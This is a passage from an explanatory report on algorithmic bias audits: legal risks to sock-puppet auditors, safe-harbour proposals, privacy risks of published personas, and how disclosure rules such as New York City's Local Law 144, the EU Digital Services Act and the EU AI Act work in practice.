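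The lawsuit has been costly for Media Matters, which laid off a dozen employees in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and says it has spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The Ninth Circuit (2025) allowed X's further lawsuits in Ireland and Singapore to continue because Media Matters had waited too long to object. X also obtained an order for the name and address of every donor (Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters*, 2024), but an appeals court suspended it. In April 2026, the Texas court ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026). An auditor who keeps a protocol from the public may still have to give it to the company during a lawsuit.

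### Other actions against auditors

X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another campaign group, over reports about hate speech on the platform. In that case X did claim a breach of its terms of service, alleging that CCDH had broken them by scraping data. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024), partly because X had not adequately alleged a loss caused by the scraping itself. X appealed. The reasoning is encouraging for auditors who publish their protocols, because it suggests that a platform can't easily use a breach of its terms to claim damages for bad publicity.

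A platform can also act without going to court. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that collected the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and closed their personal accounts in August 2021. It said that the extension endangered users' privacy and that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent exceptions for research in the public interest. Facebook closed the accounts even though the researchers had not used fake users and their extension's code was public.

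Auditors now also face pressure from governments. The attorney general of Texas announced an investigation of Media Matters on the day X sued it and later demanded documents, but a federal judge blocked the demand. The FTC opened its own investigation in 2025, and Media Matters sued to stop that too. The case was still open in May, when ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) was last updated. Neither investigation depended on whether Media Matters had published its test protocol, so better documentation would probably not have prevented them.

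### Proposals for a safe harbour

A legal safe harbour would protect auditors from some of these consequences if they followed certain rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could use temporary research accounts. Versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, have included protection for researchers who study social media.

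For AI models, the best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in 2024. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on disclosing flaws. It also asks them not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, with independent review of who qualifies so that a company can't exclude its critics. This second promise addresses a separate problem, since an auditor who can't be sued may still lose their account halfway through a test. Hundreds of people signed a letter in support of the proposal.

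Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The office declined to recommend one in October 2024, reasoning that most of the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from copyright law. No general federal safe harbour for bias audits appears to have become law by late 2026, so American auditors still depend on court rulings, prosecutors' policies and companies' voluntary promises.

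Mosnar and colleagues argued that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, permitted them to break TikTok's terms. That article requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for research on systemic risks. It doesn't mention fake accounts, so a platform could dispute their reading.

Under a safe harbour, auditors could use a published protocol, which is now mainly evidence against them, to prove that they had kept to the rules, for instance by creating no more accounts than they needed and leaving real users alone.

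### Real people in the files

Some personas are based on real people. Batzner and colleagues, for example, found some that were built from survey answers or real chat conversations. If an auditor publishes such personas, someone may be able to identify the people behind them.

The risk grows quickly with the number of traits. There are about 260 million adults in the US. If a persona definition gives a state, an age in years, one of two sexes and one of seven racial groups, the number of combinations is

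$$50 \times 70 \times 2 \times 7 = 49{,}000$$

On average, about 5,300 adults share each combination. If the auditor adds one of 500 occupations, the average falls to about 11, and adding one of ten religions lowers it to about one. People in small minorities are easier to find than these averages suggest. For example, one persona that Batzner and colleagues quote is a 73-year-old Filipino, and few people in Wyoming fit that description.

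Conversations are riskier to publish than tables because people mention details that nobody thought to remove. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

ProPublica's COMPAS files listed the names, birth dates, charges and risk scores of thousands of real defendants. Florida had already made these records public, but many more people downloaded the file than would have visited a court office. The later correction to ProPublica's data required the dates in the file but not the names.

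The logs of a sock-puppet audit also contain real people's posts, even if every persona is invented. Morosini and colleagues recorded the text and the author's user name for each post their accounts saw, then classified posts as toxic, polarising, left-leaning or right-leaning. Publishing that log would attach those labels to real people, sometimes wrongly. Removing the user names would not be enough to protect them, since anyone could search for the text. Researchers often publish only post IDs, so that when someone deletes a post, it also disappears from the data. But the missing posts make the audit harder to reproduce.

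### Reuse and stereotypes

Batzner and colleagues' warning about manipulation and profiling applies to some published materials more than others. A campaign could test its messages on personas built from Pew's political types, but Pew has already published the descriptions, so publishing them again adds little risk. A list of names with the race and income that people infer from them could help an employer discriminate, though software that guesses race from names already exists. The programs that run sock puppets are probably the most useful to a wrongdoer, because a spammer could use the same code to register accounts, pass email checks and browse at human speed.

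A persona set can also spread stereotypes. The descriptions that Batzner and colleagues collected include "You are a conservative person" and "Your race is Black", which leave the language model to supply everything else. *Marked Personas*, a 2023 study by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes than humans did when writing portraits of people. An auditor may have good reason to use a stereotype, as Keita and colleagues did with the gendered adjectives in their CVs, but someone who reuses those CVs for another purpose may not realise the stereotype was deliberate.

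Some groups rarely appear in personas. Of the 63 papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, 25 mentioned gender as a persona trait, but only five mentioned disability and three sexual orientation. Secrecy would make both crude descriptions and omissions worse, because members of a group can object to them only if they can see the personas. The better remedy is to publish each description with its source and the reason for using it.

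### Which safeguard answers which risk

| Risk | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The platform blocks the accounts during the audit | Publish after the accounts have closed | The platform may detect them without help |
| The platform recognises the next audit | Leave out account names, email services and network addresses, and change them each time | The browsing pattern may still be recognisable |
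| The platform sues | Legal advice beforehand, and a safe harbour if one exists | The platform has its own logs |
| Someone identifies a person behind a persona | Use synthetic records, or broader categories such as age brackets | The personas may be less realistic |
| Someone identifies the authors of posts in the logs | Publish totals, or only the posts' identification numbers | Others can check less |
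| Someone misuses the account software | Publish the browsing rules and share the code with vetted researchers | A skilled team can rebuild it |

When a test account belongs to an invented person, removing its identifiers protects the auditor's next audit but does nothing for privacy. Synthetic records protect the people whose data the auditor would otherwise have used, but they don't make an account script harder to recognise.

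Synthetic records work well when an audit needs only plausible combinations of traits. Morosini and colleagues drew theirs from national statistics, so no persona was a copy of anyone. Synthetic records are a poorer substitute for real conversations. Weeber and colleagues found that models respond to stated traits more often than to clues in a conversation, so replacing the conversations with invented statements of traits would change the test. The auditor could instead publish invented conversations in a similar style and let vetted reviewers see the originals. If a language model writes the invented conversations, someone has to check that it hasn't copied a real person's details into them.

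## What the law makes public and whether it holds companies to account

Auditors and companies usually decide what to publish. New York City took part of that decision away from employers in July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. Several teams have studied what employers published, so the law is the best available test of whether compulsory disclosure holds companies to account.

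### What New York employers must publish

The law covers programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a program only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what employers must post on their websites.

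| Item | Must it be public? |
|---|---|
| Dates of the latest audit and of the program's first use | Yes |
| Number of applicants and selection rate, by sex, by race and by both together | Yes |
| Impact ratio of each group | Yes, unless the group is under 2 percent of the data |
| Number of people whose sex or race is unknown | Yes |
| Source and explanation of the data | Yes |
| The jobs covered and the auditor's name | No |
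| The employer's real cut-off score | No |
| Test items, prompts, settings and analysis code | No |

The impact ratio is the kind of ratio HireVue used, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In DCWP's worked example, a program selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{170/390}{412/797} = \frac{0.436}{0.517} = 0.84$$

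Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

If a program gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are 16 men and 4 women. The published ratio of these shares is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

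### When invented applicants may replace real ones

The auditor normally has to use records of real people the program has assessed. Personas count as "test data", which the auditor may use only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. But DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as significant, and it has set no requirements for the test data. The employer only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

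In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three quarters of the reports used real records, 16 percent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. In some of the audits with test data, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. About half of each group will then score above the median whatever the program does, so the ratio will be close to 1. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

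A careful paired test with matched CVs would have the same legal status as those random numbers. The duty to explain the data presumably helped Gerchick and colleagues find the problem, but it didn't stop employers from relying on such audits.

### Most employers published nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both. Students who couldn't find an audit report had typically clicked through about 19 pages.

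The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered an enquiry said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

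Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Most of the programs may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have withheld them. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists. According to Wright and colleagues, some of those interviewed thought that many programs on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began.

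The public record could be misleading if employers with low ratios are less willing to publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 employers have a low ratio, and that 5 percent of those publish, compared with 30 percent of the others. The public would see 20 reports, two of them with a low ratio, and might conclude that 10 percent of employers have a low ratio when 40 percent do.

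Gerchick and colleagues reported what looks like a very different result, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had the same 9-in-386 chance of being low, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

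$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{9}{386}\right)^{23} \approx 42\%$$

Although the ratios within an audit aren't really independent and the two samples differ, a reader who saw only one of the headline figures would get a very incomplete picture.

### What the published tables leave out

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the program had selected either none or all of them. DCWP's own example has 250 such people. For Black applicants, the limits are

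$$\frac{170}{390+250} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{170+250}{390+250}$$

or 27 to 66 percent. If the white selection rate stays the same, the Black rate is between 0.51 and 1.27 times the white rate, although the published ratio is 0.84. Both extremes are very unlikely. Across the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, but only 28 percent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Outsiders can do this calculation only because employers have to publish the number of unknown applicants.

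Other gaps can't be fixed this way. Although the law requires the date of the program's first use, 86 percent of audits omitted it, and 62 percent didn't identify the job. Some employers or auditors erased earlier results by posting each new report at the same web address. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue software that probably included results from the same underlying analyses. An employer may legally share an audit with others if it contributed data or is new to the program, but readers often can't tell how much of the published result describes the employer whose website they are on.

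### When a program passes overall but fails job by job

Combining data from different jobs can hide bias completely. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* gives the example of a program that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by white rate |
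|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar using about 4.2 million real applications, rather than personas, to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, whose models then recommended them or didn't. Forty percent of the applicants had stated their race.

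The models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately and counted it as a problem only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By that standard, 10.6 percent of positions disadvantaged Black applicants. Those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people, and 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

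The study's findings don't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that the job requires it. The study also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and its data come from one company. But it shows how little a pooled ratio can reveal. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported that its results met the four-fifths rule overall, and the study's overall figures agree.

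An employer could publish that 0.90 under Local Law 144. DCWP's example combines records from several employers, and the agency confirms in its official answers that those employers needn't have been hiring for the same type of position.

Pooling does have a legitimate purpose, since one position may have too few applicants to support a conclusion. Suppose a program recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 14 of 30 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.78, but the test that Bommasani and colleagues used gives

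$$z = \frac{0.600 - 0.467}{\sqrt{0.569 \times 0.431 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{30}\right)}} = 1.29$$

where 0.569 is the selection rate for both groups together. The usual threshold is 1.96, so chance could easily explain the difference. An auditor should therefore publish both the pooled result and the result for each position, with the number of applicants behind every figure.

Persona audits need the same detail. An auditor who tests a program on ten kinds of job and reports one average could miss gaps that run in opposite directions and cancel out, just as the pooled analysis of X missed differences between personas. Publishing CV personas would not have helped anyone test pymetrics, because its models scored how people played games rather than CVs. The Stanford team needed the company's own records, which pymetrics supplied under an agreement that protected its proprietary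 information but did not let it edit or veto the findings.

Some harms don't show up in any single employer's audit, even if every position is audited separately. For example, among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the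 Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP had taken those 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU. Publishing audits had therefore helped outside researchers give the regulator a list of companies to check. But because companies got onto the list by publishing an audit, one that had illegally published nothing was less likely to be reviewed.

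DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, look for violations without waiting for complaints, or investigate every potential problem the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.) Since then, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has required a study and a published report on how such software affects employees.

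### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has assessed and reduced certain risks to society, including discrimination. Article 37 requires the audit report to describe what the auditor examined and the methodology used.

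Under Article 42, the company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. The company may remove information that it considers confidential, or that could create a security weakness, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, with the company's reasons for the removals.

A report can meet these requirements without any persona test. If the auditor used sock puppets, the company could try to remove the account scripts from the public version on the grounds that they are confidential or pose a security risk. The company receives the full report, so the removal would hide the test only from the public.

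Under Article 40, approved researchers can also apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data on these risks, using a procedure that opened in October 2025. The platform may object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but then it has to propose an alternative. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. They can see only the data they need for an approved project, not every test a platform has run.

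The Commission has enforced some of these duties. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. The resulting duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

When the duties take effect, the company that supplies the software will have to examine its data for bias and write technical documentation. The documentation must cover the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures of potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports. An auditor could rebuild much of a persona test from it. But the supplier only has to keep it available to the authorities, who must protect any trade secrets it contains. Hiring software doesn't need an outside audit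 either, because the supplier can assess its own compliance.

Some information will be public because suppliers have to register high-risk systems in an EU database and include the instructions for use. These should state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups, so readers might see a result without the test behind it, as they do in New York. Regulators will also be able to see the test data, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a new test if the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates.

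### American federal and state rules

No general federal law requires an employer to publish a bias audit. Under guidelines from 1978, employers should keep records of how their selection methods affect different groups, mainly so that federal agencies can inspect them. An April 2025 executive order directed those agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. Rejected applicants can still sue, and may then obtain test records through the court.

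*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two newer state laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use AI. As of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on those notices. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and will require employers to name the software and describe the personal data it uses. It doesn't require a bias audit, but a court may consider evidence of testing when judging a discrimination claim. California's employment regulations have a similar provision and require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years.

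| Law | What the public gets | What stays with the company or a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Results by sex and race, with the data source | Test items, code and the full audit |
| EU Digital Services Act | Audit report with its method, after removals | The complete report |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A database entry with instructions for use | Test procedures, data and reports |
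| Illinois and Connecticut | No audit results; notices go to the people affected | Any bias tests |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish a persona definition or a complete protocol.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies have serious reasons to resist disclosure. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that hiring software vendors often refused to release data, citing proprietary systems or sensitive personal information. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access too. Publishing enough of a program's answers could help a competitor imitate it, and publishing selection rates for every position might reveal an employer's hiring plans.

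These are good reasons to withhold a model's code and applicants' records, but they apply much less to an auditor's invented CVs, because publishing those reveals nothing about how the program works. Publishing the program's answers reveals a little more, but a few thousand yes-or-no answers would be little help in copying a commercial product. The pymetrics study also shows that researchers can protect a company's secrets and still publish findings the company would dislike. Bommasani and colleagues worry, however, that such findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, which is one reason they want legislators to consider requiring access.

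The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. An employer that obeys Local Law 144 and publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives any rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, even if the employer has a lawful explanation. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, for a single continuing violation. A large discrimination case can cost much more, and the employer may think the city is unlikely to notice the violation. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal safe harbour protects employers who publish. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their audits, conducted through lawyers so that the findings may stay out of court.

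Legislators could protect employers who publish a complete audit and promptly fix the problems it finds, for instance by limiting penalties for the period before the fix. Complete immunity would go too far, because an employer could then publish proof of discrimination and keep discriminating. The rules in Connecticut and California instead let courts consider an employer's testing, which gives employers a reason to test but not to publish the results before someone sues.

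### Disclosure, enforcement or audience

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures from before the law took effect and most employers have published nothing. Its failures to hold companies publicly accountable are easier to explain.

The most basic problem is that employers decide whether the law covers them and the city rarely checks. Better disclosure rules can't fix this, because even if the law had required employers to publish every persona and prompt, the 23 that said it didn't apply to them would still have published nothing. People familiar with the drafting told Groves and colleagues that software makers and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition.

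Stricter enforcement of the present rules would not be enough either, because many of the additional tables would pool results across jobs and lack the race of many applicants. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that with a client's dataset, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would never do so. Readers could not detect such selection from a summary. They would need the rule for choosing the records or, in a persona audit, the test items.

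The published audits are also meant for job seekers, who can do little with them. They were supposed to compare audits and avoid unfair employers, but few can turn down a job because of an impact ratio. They can ask for a different selection process, but DCWP's rule doesn't oblige the employer to provide one. The companies that make the software could repair it, but the law places no duty on them. In the face analysis audits, by contrast, the researchers named the software's makers, whose customers could compare their products.

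Some companies learned from their own audits. One auditor described clients who first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data but eventually accepted the result. This benefit came from testing and would have been possible without publication.

Weak enforcement and employers' freedom to exempt themselves therefore seem to be the main failures, followed by inadequate disclosure. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU read the audits closely but could not order anyone to correct them. DCWP, which could impose fines, missed most of the potential problems.

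Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before they use a program, and that the regulator keep all the audits on one public website. Employers who consider themselves exempt could avoid this system too, unless they had to register the program and give their reasons. The regulator could check the test items from persona audits and keep them confidential, including from the company, but it would need staff who could judge them. DCWP already had access to experts in the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it seldom consulted them.
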